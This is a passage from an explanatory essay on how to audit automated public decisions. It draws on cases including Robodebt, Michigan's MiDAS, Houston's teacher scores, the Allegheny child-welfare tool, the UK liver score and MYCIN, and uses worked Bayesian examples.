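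These differences could affect a teacher's job. The school board classed teachers with an index of −2 or lower as ineffective and wanted to keep no more than 15% of them. In each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20% to 25% of these teachers left.

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. It also conceded that teachers had too little information to reproduce their scores. Even the teachers' expert witness, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, could not replicate the scores. Each score also depends on the results of all the pupils with whom the teacher's own are compared, so a teacher would need their data too. If someone found a mistake in a score, the district would not promptly correct it.

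The Houston Federation of Teachers and several teachers sued the school district in 2014. In a pretrial ruling in May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith granted part of the district's motion but refused to dismiss the claim that it had denied teachers procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must learn the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. The judge found ample support for the claim that Houston's teachers could not get that much detail. His reasoning here did not depend on proof that any particular score was wrong.

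The parties settled that October. According to the union statement reproduced by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reported that the district also paid $237,000 in legal fees. The full effect on teachers is harder to measure. The court identified twelve union members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without a formal termination hearing. Dozens of other teachers left with severance packages after the district, citing performance and a lack of student progress, proposed to dismiss them or not renew their contracts.

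### Why the errors lasted

Automated systems applied one bad rule in hundreds of thousands of decisions, most of them too small to be worth a lawsuit. The average Robodebt was about A$4,100, a serious sum for someone on benefits but not enough to pay for a lawyer and an expert. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while 62,784 went unchallenged until the agency's own review. When only about 7% of cases are appealed, even a very high success rate on appeal may not reveal the size of the problem.

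The burden of proof mattered as much as the arithmetic. Michigan's reviewers reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. Missing figures had originally counted against the claimant, but once the agency had to prove its case, they counted against the agency instead, and thousands of fraud findings were reversed without any new evidence.

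Vendor secrecy was decisive only in Houston. Access to source code would have added little in Australia, where the department's lawyers could see the legal problem from one sentence describing the averaging. Officials kept that sentence out of the Cabinet proposal. Michigan's averaging would have been just as easy to question if the agency had explained it to the people it accused.

No independent reviewer could both discover the fault and stop the system. The Australian tribunal could reject individual debts, but the department went on applying the same rule to everyone else. The Ombudsman looked at the whole scheme but depended on officials for information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman and that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.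 It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not specify a power to suspend them.

### How common are automated decisions now?

It is hard to say why this has become a public concern, partly because agencies disclose so little. In October 2025, Australia's information regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, identified 64 statutes that allow computer programs to make official decisions, and 23 agencies with authority to use them. It then searched the agencies' websites as a member of the public might. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, but none was clear about how. Nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it. The regulator found no published policy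 on automated decisions at any of the 23.

The regulator did not assume that agencies with the authority to automate were doing so. For 17 of the agencies, it found no sign that they used automation, in their published information or elsewhere. Much of what the Australian government does automate is also simple, such as calculating a payment from a formula in the law. But Robodebt was simple too, so this offers limited reassurance.

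Some current systems give staff little room to intervene. In 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research organisation, criticised the tool the government uses to set older people's level of home care. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, the tool often underestimated people's needs, and assessors were not allowed to adjust the results. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected in *Computer says no* (2025) to the use of a computer-generated "Transplant Benefit Score" in allocating livers.

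The Australian review covered only public bodies, and the publication duties it tested do not apply to private firms such as lenders, which have automated credit scoring for decades.

### Are human decision-makers any easier to check?

If people made these decisions instead, the decisions would also be hard to check. A caseworker who rejects a claim from experience may leave only a few lines in a file, and if asked about it months later, she may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision. A colleague might decide the same file differently. An auditor can't make her decide it again without remembering the first time, or give her 10,000 invented claims to see whether she treats foreign names with more suspicion, but can do both with software. Experts also aren't reliably more accurate. At Great Ormond Street, the simple algorithm diagnosed more babies correctly than the hospital's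 doctors did.

The three failures partly support this argument. People, not software, misled the Ombudsman. The Australian government also had records of how it calculated each debt, so it can now sort claimants by whether averaging produced all or part of their alleged debt, and by whether it later recalculated the amount. If thousands of officials had raised the debts on their own hunches, nobody could have traced them to a common error, and much of the money might never have been refunded.

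Michigan's figures allow only a rough comparison between people and software. The agency reversed 44% of findings when an investigator had taken part and 85% when none had. This may mean that investigators caught mistakes, or that the agency sent them stronger cases. Investigators also started from accusations the computer had already made, so 44% is not the error rate of people working alone. The averaging behind most of the reversals in the progress report occurred in cases that involved staff, and adding a person does little good if that person applies the same faulty rule.

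Software is easier to check than a caseworker only if the organisation has kept the inputs, the rule and the version used for each decision, and an independent reviewer can use them. The teachers in Houston could not rerun SAS's calculations, although SAS could. Even a reviewer with full access would get A$5,200 again by rerunning the averaging program for the woman in the example. To find the error, the reviewer has to replace the average with her actual pay for each fortnight, which brings the debt to zero.

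Even when records make it possible to correct past decisions, someone has to order the corrections. Michigan and Australia both had the records to reopen decisions on a large scale, but each took years to begin.

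## Which choices stay hidden when the formula is published?

Suppose the agency publishes its whole fraud model: the 1% prior, the 90% and 5% for each warning sign, Bayes' rule and the 50% threshold. The claimant with both signs can recalculate her 76.6% by hand. She still can't tell why the agency chose those numbers, or what her result would have been under other choices it could have defended equally well.

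### What the model predicts, and from which cases

A developer first decides what the model should predict, which statisticians call the target variable. Fraud is hard to observe, so an agency may instead predict something its files record, such as overpayment. Suppose 3% of claims involve an overpayment, the two signs each appear in 90% of these claims and 5% of the others, and a third of the overpaid claimants meant to deceive the agency. A claim with both signs then has a 90.9% probability of overpayment. If the signs are equally common in deliberate and innocent overpayments, its probability of fraud is only 30.3%. The agency could label the 90.9% "overpayment" or "fraud" without changing the formula. Michigan's agency confused overpayment with fraud when it treated mismatched wages as proof of intent.

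The developer also has to choose which past cases to learn from. Suppose the agency took its figures from 10,000 old claims and had found fraud in 100 of them, 90 with the first sign and ten without. It had investigated every claim with the sign but only one in nine of the rest. If fraud was as common in the claims it skipped as in the claims without the sign that it investigated, there were really 90 frauds without the sign and 180 in total. The true prior is then 1.8%, and the sign appears in only half of fraudulent claims. The 15.4% for a claim with the sign is still correct, because staff had investigated all of those. For a claim without it, the model gives 0.1%, but the correct figure is about 1%. As long as the agency keeps investigating in the same way, its records will seem to confirm the model.

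Another hidden choice is which factors to include. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020), a paper on software that helps groups build Bayesian networks, uses a training problem about a swimmer who tests positive for steroids. After two positive samples, the probability that she cheated is 95.79%. It drops to 49.24% when the network includes a medicine she was taking, which can trigger a positive test. Without a variable for the medicine, the probability would have stayed at 95.79%, and the formula would not have shown that anything was missing.

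Even a yes-or-no factor needs a cut-off. Suppose the agency counts an address mismatch only once it has lasted 60 days. Suppose also that mismatches that long appear in 80% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones. If nobody has checked the second sign, the formula gives a claimant who moved 61 days ago a 28.8% probability of fraud and one who moved 59 days ago a 0.2% probability. Under the original rule, both would get 15.4%.

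### Where the probabilities come from

Treating the two signs as independent is also a choice. If 45% of the honest claimants who show the first sign also show the second, the second sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.45 = 2 instead of 18. The posterior then falls from 76.6% to 26.7%, and the agency would no longer flag the claim at its 50% threshold.

A prior depends on whom the developer counts. Perhaps 1% of all benefit claims are fraudulent, but only 0.3% of pensioners' claims are. With 0.3% as the prior, a pensioner with both signs would have a 49.4% probability of fraud, just under the threshold. Both rates could be accurate, so the developer has to decide which group's rate to use.

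When developers have no data from which to estimate probabilities, they ask experts for them. A variable with five influences, each at one of three levels, needs a row of probabilities for each of 243 combinations. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues had to fill a large table of this kind for a network that assessed the design of nuclear safety systems (*Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, 1998). They pointed out that experts who have always relied on intuition may not explicitly know at first how they believe the variables depend on one another.

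Littlewood and colleagues asked the expert for orderings, such as which influences mattered more, instead of every individual number. They built smaller tables for the most important influences and adjusted them in simple linear steps to allow for the others. Many of the final entries came from this adjustment rule, so a reader of the finished table would have no way of knowing how they were produced. Littlewood and colleagues hoped that networks like theirs would make an assessor's reasoning auditable, but they described their own as a first, unvalidated version.

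Another problem is that a group of experts may follow its most opinionated member. The Delphi method is designed to prevent this. In the version that Nicholson and colleagues built into BARD, each participant answers alone before seeing anyone else's work. The participants then compare their answers anonymously, discuss them with a moderator and revise their own. Since people are often uneasy about stating an exact probability, some methods let them give a range or a verbal description, which someone then has to turn into a table entry. If an expert says "between 80% and 95%" and the developer enters 90%, a later auditor will see only the 90% unless somebody kept notes. Nicholson and colleagues reported that there was no accepted standard for recording where the parts of a network came from and how reliable they were.

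### Missing records and the cost of a mistake

Some claimants will have no entry in the second register. For a claim with the first sign, ignoring the gap gives a 15.4% probability of fraud, while recording that register's sign as absent gives 1.9%. A developer could also treat the gap itself as evidence. Suppose the entry is missing for 40% of fraudulent claimants and 10% of honest ones, whether or not they show the first sign. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the probability of fraud from 15.4% to 42.1%. This may be good statistics, but it also counts against honest people who are missing from the register because they recently arrived in the country.

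The last choice is how bad the agency considers a missed fraud relative to a false alarm, which sets the threshold. If it considers a missed fraud nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The claim whose probability of fraud fell to 26.7% after the agency corrected for the overlap is above this threshold, so it is flagged again. A claimant could show that the agency had overestimated the probability of fraud and still lose her payments because of a policy judgement that is not part of the probability model.

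For each of these choices, a reviewer would need a different record:

| Choice | Record that would let a reviewer judge it |
|---|---|
| Target variable | The definition of the outcome, and who decided whether each past case met it |
| Data | How each past case got into the file, who is missing from it, and results from some claims picked at random |
| Included factors | Every factor the developer tried, with the model's performance with and without it |
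| Cut-offs | The alternatives considered, and how many people fall just either side |
| Dependencies | How often the signs occur together, counted separately for honest and fraudulent claims |
| Prior | The group and the dates behind the count |
| Experts' probabilities | The experts' names, the questions, each person's first answer and the reasons for any revision |
| Missing data | How often each entry is missing, for whom, and what the program does about it |
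| Costs behind the threshold | The two costs, who set them and with what authority |

### How far can one number move the result?

An auditor also needs to know which choices make a difference. One-way sensitivity analysis changes one number, holds the rest fixed and recalculates the result. For a claim with one sign, let f be the share of honest claims that show it. The posterior is

P(fraud | sign) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99f)

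which gives 47.6% if f is 1%, 15.4% if it is 5% and 8.3% if it is 10%. An error of a few percentage points in f therefore matters a great deal, especially when f is small.

Every Bayesian network behaves in a similar way. Any one table entry, x, appears at most once in the product that gives the probability of a complete combination of values. When x changes, the other entries in its row have to change too, so that the row still adds up to 1. If they change in proportion, the sum of any set of these products is a linear function of x. By Bayes' rule, a posterior is one such sum divided by another:

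posterior = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

The other entries and the evidence determine a, b, c and d. Only their proportions matter, so three calculations with different values of x usually fix the whole curve.

The auditor can then find where the decision changes. A claim with one sign reaches the 50% threshold only if f is below about 0.9%. With both signs present, the rate for the second sign could rise from 5% to 16.4% before the claim fell below the threshold, so that decision looks safe.

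Changing two numbers together can change the decision even when changing either one alone does not. If only one sign's rate among honest claimants is really 10% instead of 5%, the posterior for a claim with both signs is 62.1%, and the agency still flags it. If both rates are 10%, honest claims with both signs are four times as common as the model assumes, the posterior is 45.0%, and the agency would not flag the claim. An auditor who changed one rate at a time would conclude that neither error mattered. Both errors could easily occur together, for instance if the rates came from the same outdated survey.

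The overlap between the signs is even harder to find this way, because neither table has an entry for it. Varying each rate between 1% and 10% would never bring the posterior near 26.7%. The auditor has to think of adding an arrow between the signs. Testing the entries two at a time is feasible but laborious. CHILD, for example, has 230 numbers, which make 26,335 pairs.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

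Sensitivity analysis starts from one developer's model, but another developer could have built a different one from the same records. Suppose the agency wants to ask some claimants for an extra document, and one developer proposes asking everyone with the first sign while a colleague proposes asking everyone with the second. In the fraud example, each rule selects 585 of 10,000 claims, including 90 of the 100 frauds, and classifies 94.95% of all claims correctly. Only about 106 claims show both signs and would get a request under either rule. The choice of rule determines which of two other groups, each of about 479 people, also gets one.

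Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Readers can't detect it from a published accuracy figure or from the formula of the model an agency chose. Experts can make different choices even when they study the same evidence. For example, two DNA programs can report different likelihood ratios for the same sample.

Two academics, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, have led the development of risk models for child welfare agencies in several US counties. *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, by Ho and Burke for the Associated Press, compares the factors used in these models. The developers left criminal history and ZIP codes out of the Los Angeles model because residents feared that it would reinforce racial bias, but they continued to use both around Pittsburgh. In Douglas County, Colorado,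 they studied whether to include race and decided against it. Oregon built its own model, inspired by the Pittsburgh one, which included race and then applied a "fairness correction". The state dropped the model in 2022. A family with the same history could therefore get a different assessment in another county.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Pittsburgh model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County has used since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool estimates a probability for each child and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the cases in the developers' test data.

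Outsiders learned in stages how the tool worked. Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, had a list of its variables, but the county and its contractors refused to give her the weights. She pointed out that without them, nobody could tell whether a given factor raised or lowered a family's score. By 2020, the weights were available on request, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020).

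The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group obtained the weights for several versions of the model, about 800 variables on referrals from 2010 to 2014, and three months of live data from 2021, so they could retrain the model and see the effects of other choices. They concentrated on the version in use in July 2021, which the county has since replaced. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes the results.

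The model predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm, but an older version of the page referred to removal. The difference matters because some children are harmed without being removed, and removal is the county's own decision. A high score can lead to an investigation and then to a removal, so the prediction may help cause the outcome it predicts.

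The first choice is how to combine the children's scores once the formula has calculated them. The screener sees one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. Suppose the alleged victim is five years old and scores 5, while two older siblings score 10 and 18. Under the county's rules, this case is "high risk" because someone in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The county must then investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. In the historical data, these rules would have put 33% of Black households in the high-risk group, against 20% of other households. The scores of individual children had been similar between the two groups except at the extremes. Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

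The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, but the county uses the tool for households. When the reviewers measured accuracy for households, they sometimes found that it was lower and that racial differences were larger.

The developers' 2017 report described one statistical cut-off for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary". The choice of variables affected accuracy much less than it affected families. The ACLU team retrained the model without certain groups of variables and compared the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child whom the county later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child it did not remove. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The original model scored 0.739. Without juvenile probation records it scored 0.737, but the share of affected families in the high-risk group fell by more than 10%. Dropping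 every variable that recorded whether someone had *ever* been in jail, on probation or eligible for certain benefits also gave 0.737.

Some of these variables stay with a family permanently. Past jail records affected 65% of the Black households in the data and 40% of the others. People whose alleged abuser had a record of mental health or addiction services could score up to three points higher than people whose other inputs to the model were the same.

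These results show that the county could have dropped some contested factors with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that doing so would have removed the racial gap. For referrals with records for five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Retraining without the "ever" variables narrowed this gap from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

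The ACLU team asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published. The developers answered some questions from Ho and Burke. They said that their work was transparent, that they had published the variables and methods for each fully implemented model, and that they had tested their models against outside data. They said the "rather arbitrary" footnote concerned an exploration, over five years earlier, of more than 800 variables. They did not explain why they had chosen different factors in different places. The county defended its use of disability benefits partly by saying that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. It also said it had removed some variables over time, including welfare benefits and birth records.

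The county's main argument is that its staff did worse without the tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, before 2016 screeners declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Replying to an ethical review it had commissioned, the department (2017) agreed that not using a more accurate method would be ethically questionable. Its director said workers shouldn't have to make about 15,000 screening decisions a year with very imperfect information (quoted in WHYY, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*). Officials also stressed that staff can override the tool.

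This is a serious argument for using a model, but it doesn't justify every choice in this one. The retrained versions were almost as accurate, so the county could probably have dropped the contested factors and kept most of the benefit it claims. The 27% and 48% also depend on how the county decided which cases were high-risk.

### The UK's liver score

Britain's Transplant Benefit Score, which Big Brother Watch objected to, has helped decide who gets a donated liver since March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its patients by need. The new scheme's designers wanted to compare patients nationally by how much they would gain from a transplant.

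NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a simple difference:

benefit = predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival on the waiting list

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that each prediction comes from a statistical model, and that the models together use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score in the main group gets the first offer, but patients could not easily calculate their scores by hand.

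Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, examined how the score affects patients of different ages. The Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed 2,093 patients between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' data with representative synthetic data and calculated the scores. They compared how ill the patients were using established measures such as UKELD, the British score for the severity of liver disease.

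| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients were no sicker by the usual measure, but their benefit scores were nearly twice as high. Almost all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were sick enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger ones first had to become severely ill. Attia and colleagues found no such priority by age in the American scheme or in Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries.

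Two of the choices in the fraud example reappear here, and one is the target. It counts only the first five years, so no patient can gain more than about 1,826 days, and both age groups come close to that limit after a transplant. A 30-year-old who might live another 40 years gets no more credit than a 65-year-old who might live another ten. The published definition states the five-year limit, but readers have to work out its effect on younger patients themselves.

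The other is the data. Attia and colleagues warned that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list records might make the predictions less accurate. For example, if doctors used to find livers quickly for the sickest young patients, few of those patients would have died waiting, and a model trained on their records could underestimate young people's risk of dying without a transplant. The study does not establish that this happened. It modelled patients from one unit, and it's possible that older patients with the same blood results do die sooner.

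NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. Attia and colleagues acknowledged that short-term waiting-list deaths had fallen and that death rates had evened out across age groups, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. But they argued that waiting-list deaths alone don't measure the full benefit of a transplant.

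The organisation's own monitoring shows more mixed results. In October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compared patients before and after the change. Before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the change, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

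The review also records revisions to the score. In October 2022, the organisation updated the estimates behind both survival models. In May 2023, after a discussion in its monitoring committee, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant. As in Allegheny, people had to decide whether to keep a factor that improved the statistics.

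One entry describes an error that nobody could have found by reading the formula. On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes and also introduced an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients were listed by name when the system matched a liver, and staff removed it eight days later.

The organisation has since formally reviewed the liver scheme. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the review followed monitoring by liver doctors and feedback on the scheme. In late 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still helping to evaluate and introduce any changes required, "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged".

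## Can a reviewer follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion?

Even with a record of every modelling choice, a reviewer still has to check how the software got from a person's evidence to their result. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, seemed to make this easy by printing the relevant rules in English when a doctor asked why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion.

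### How MYCIN replayed its rules

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, and if a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal. The program kept a "history tree" of these steps. For each goal, the tree recorded any question the program had asked the doctor, the rules it had tried and why any of them had failed.

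The explanation commands began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN team, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then wrote a translator that turned the rules into English. Randall Davis renamed the command WHY, let users repeat it to move up the history tree, and added HOW to move down it.

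In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe an exchange in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, including that the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative, a classification based on a laboratory stain. It then prints Rule 37, under which an infection from outside the hospital would be "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, for one family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up Rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. If the doctor asks HOW the program knows that the organism is gram-negative, it answers that the doctor said so in reply to question 11.

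A replay of the rules MYCIN applied is very useful to an auditor, because anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can point to a particular rule or input. But the rules did not contain the medical reasons behind them, so it could not explain why a conclusion followed from its conditions. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) adds that it was very hard to get a coherent argument out of MYCIN when it had chained many rules together.

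### What the certainty factors concealed

The 0.8 in Rule 37 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how far the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them with the formula

x + y − xy

Combining factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The formula has no term for how the two findings are related, and a doctor could easily mistake the 0.8 for a probability of 80%.

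Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out what such numbers could mean in terms of probability. In the version he gives in a later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a positive certainty factor corresponds to a likelihood ratio (LR):

certainty factor = 1 − 1/LR

A factor of 0.6 is then a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 is a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 5, which converts back to a factor of 0.8. MYCIN's formula in effect multiplied likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If the second finding just repeats the first, the combined factor should stay at 0.6. The 0.8 is also not a probability, since a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a probability of 10% to 36% and a probability of 50% to 83%.

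In the fraud example, each of the two warning signs has a likelihood ratio of 18, or a certainty factor of 0.944, and their combined factor is 0.997. If the signs overlap so that their joint ratio is only 36, the probability of fraud falls from 76.6% to 26.7%, but the combined factor falls only to 0.972, which a reviewer might consider a small change.

MYCIN's problem was worse because it had to choose among many organisms. Even if two findings are independent among patients with the same organism, they will usually be related among patients who have any organism except, say, *Staphylococcus*, because the first finding is a clue to which of the other organisms is present and so to the second finding. Heckerman concluded that the formula made stronger assumptions than the "idiot's Bayes" model that certainty factors were meant to improve on.

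In 1976, Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, derived a substantial part of the scheme from probability theory and pointed out independence assumptions that its designers had not stated. He also found that the scheme could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Under the original definition, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 80% to 90% removes half of the remaining doubt and gets a factor of 0.5. Evidence that raises another hypothesis from 20% to 80% removes three quarters of the doubt and gets 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher.

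The certainty factors also mixed probability with other considerations. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by the MYCIN team, describes a rule that suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*. Its factor was higher than the probability alone would justify, because these bacteria often cause fatal infections and resist most common antibiotics. The harm from missing a case, which belongs in a decision threshold, was thus counted as part of the evidence. A low factor could mean that the evidence was weak, or that the expert had doubts about the rule. When the team discussed by email in 1976 how to define the numbers more precisely, Jan Aikins worried that doctors elsewhere would choose different numbers. "By defining our CF's at all rigorously, we're inviting disagreement," she wrote, though an auditor would want that disagreement.

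MYCIN's formula for combining evidence changed in about 1977. The original formula totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total for. If many rules supported a conclusion with a total of 0.999 and a single rule opposed it with 0.8, the result was 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold for treating a conclusion as known. The new formula divided the difference by one minus the smaller total, which gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995. A list of the rules used and their certainty factors would be identical under both formulas.

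### Good advice from a doubtful calculation

Despite all this, MYCIN's advice was good. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much its exact numbers mattered. They rounded every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases, with the results reported in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*:

| Intervals in the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different therapy |
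|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even on the coarsest scale, where a positive factor could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same therapy. The team said this was because MYCIN's chains of rules were short, many conclusions rested on a single rule, and one drug often works against several organisms. Adams also thought that short chains and simple hypotheses had protected the program and warned that the method might not do as well in other fields.

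The experiment used only ten cases and varied the factors without testing the formula that combined them. Still, a reviewer who looked only at MYCIN's advice could reasonably have approved it and missed a serious fault that examining the calculation would have revealed. The team had noticed many of the same problems by January 1976, but it kept certainty factors largely because the program was performing so well. Shortliffe, who had created them with Bruce Buchanan, later described their limitations himself. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* recommends Bayesian networks, also known as belief networks, as a promising alternative.

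### Explaining away

One of Heckerman's examples shows how a chain of sensible rules can lead to the wrong conclusion. Mr Holmes gets calls from two neighbours who say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Under his rules, the calls support an alarm with a combined certainty factor of 0.95, and an alarm supports a burglary with a factor of 0.99, which gives a factor of 0.94 for a burglary. Then he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. One rule leads from the radio report to an earthquake, another from an earthquake to an alarm, and the earlier rule from an alarm to a burglary. MYCIN's formulas would therefore raise the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99, but the news should lower it, because an earthquake would account for the alarm.

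This effect, in which evidence for one cause lowers the probability of another, is called "explaining away". It can matter a great deal to a benefit claimant. Suppose the first warning sign is an address mismatch, and 10% of claimants, honest or not, have recently moved house. The mismatch appears in 90% of fraudulent claims whether or not the claimant has moved. Among honest claims, it appears in 41% of those from people who have moved and 1% of the rest, which still averages 5%. Of 100,000 claims, 5,850 will show the mismatch:

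| | Recently moved | Not recently moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 810 |
| Honest | 4,059 | 891 |

The probability of fraud given a mismatch is 900 / 5,850, or 15.4%. This probability drops to 90 / 4,149, or 2.2%, if the agency learns that the claimant has moved, and rises to 47.6% if it learns that she has not.

A rule that a recent move counts against fraud cannot capture this. If the agency has not yet compared her addresses, a move should leave the probability of fraud at 1%. Heckerman found the same problem with a rule that an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the rule would apply even when no alarm had sounded. To represent such cases accurately, a designer would need a separate rule for every combination of observations.

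A Bayesian network handles explaining away automatically, but it has no single chain of steps for a reviewer to replay. New evidence can change probabilities both along the arrows and against them, and its effect depends on what else the agency knows. The software in effect adds up the probabilities of every combination that fits the evidence, as in the table above. Two unknown variables give only four combinations, but a larger network can have billions. Lacave and Díez argue in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* that this makes the reasoning harder to explain than in systems that imitate human reasoning, and good explanations more necessary.

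In one respect, though, a network is easier to audit than MYCIN was, because a reviewer can spot the independence assumptions from the missing arrows and challenge them.

### Weights of evidence

One way to explain a result is to list the weights of evidence, as a scorecard does, so that people can see how much each finding contributed. With base-10 logarithms, an increase of one point multiplies the odds by ten. For the claim with both warning signs, the prior odds, the two signs and the total are

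−2.00 + 1.26 + 1.26 = 0.51

(The rounded figures add up to 0.52, but the exact sum rounds to 0.51.) The exact sum converts back to odds of 3.27 to 1, or a probability of 76.6%. The explanation is easy to read, and it is complete because these three numbers determine the result. Heckerman found that the logarithm of the odds is the only scale on which changes in belief add up while meeting the requirements he took from MYCIN's designers.

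The simple list works only if the signs are independent. If they overlap and their joint likelihood ratio is 36, whichever sign comes first gets a weight of 1.26 and the other gets only 0.30. The total is −0.44 in either order, but calling one sign strong evidence and the other weak is misleading, because their weights would swap if the agency entered them in the opposite order. In the example of the claimant who moved house, a recent move has a weight of zero by itself and −0.91 after the agency enters the mismatch. Any list of weights therefore needs to state which evidence the software had already included when it calculated each one.

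Some systems express probabilities in words. Lacave and Díez describe a method by Christopher Elsaesser that used "a great deal more likely" whenever a probability rose at least fivefold. The method would use that phrase if the probability that a claim is fraudulent rose from 1% to 15.4%, even though the claimant is still probably honest. In a later experiment, Elsaesser and Max Henrion found that people's choice of words depended more on the difference between two probabilities than on their ratio.

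### The most probable explanation

Another method is to find the combination of unobserved facts that is most probable given the evidence. For a claim with an address mismatch, the table gives "honest and recently moved", with a probability of 4,059 / 5,850, or 69.4%. In medicine, the most probable explanation might be a combination of diseases that explains all of a patient's symptoms.

The most probable explanation can be misleading when the probability is spread over many combinations. Suppose a network records whether a claim is fraudulent and, if so, which of three types of fraud it involves. If each type has a probability of 20%, "honest" is the most probable explanation at 40%, although the claim has a 60% chance of being fraudulent. A reviewer should therefore ask for the probability of the explanation and for the next most probable explanations.

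Some methods also assign a value to every unobserved variable, including many that are irrelevant to the question. Researchers have developed ways to leave these out, but Lacave and Díez note that methods of this kind generally aim only to find the most probable explanations, not to justify why those are more probable than the alternatives.

### Turning the network into a flowchart

An auditor who cares only about the decision can compile the network and its threshold into a decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one fact at a time and always reaches the same decision as the original model.

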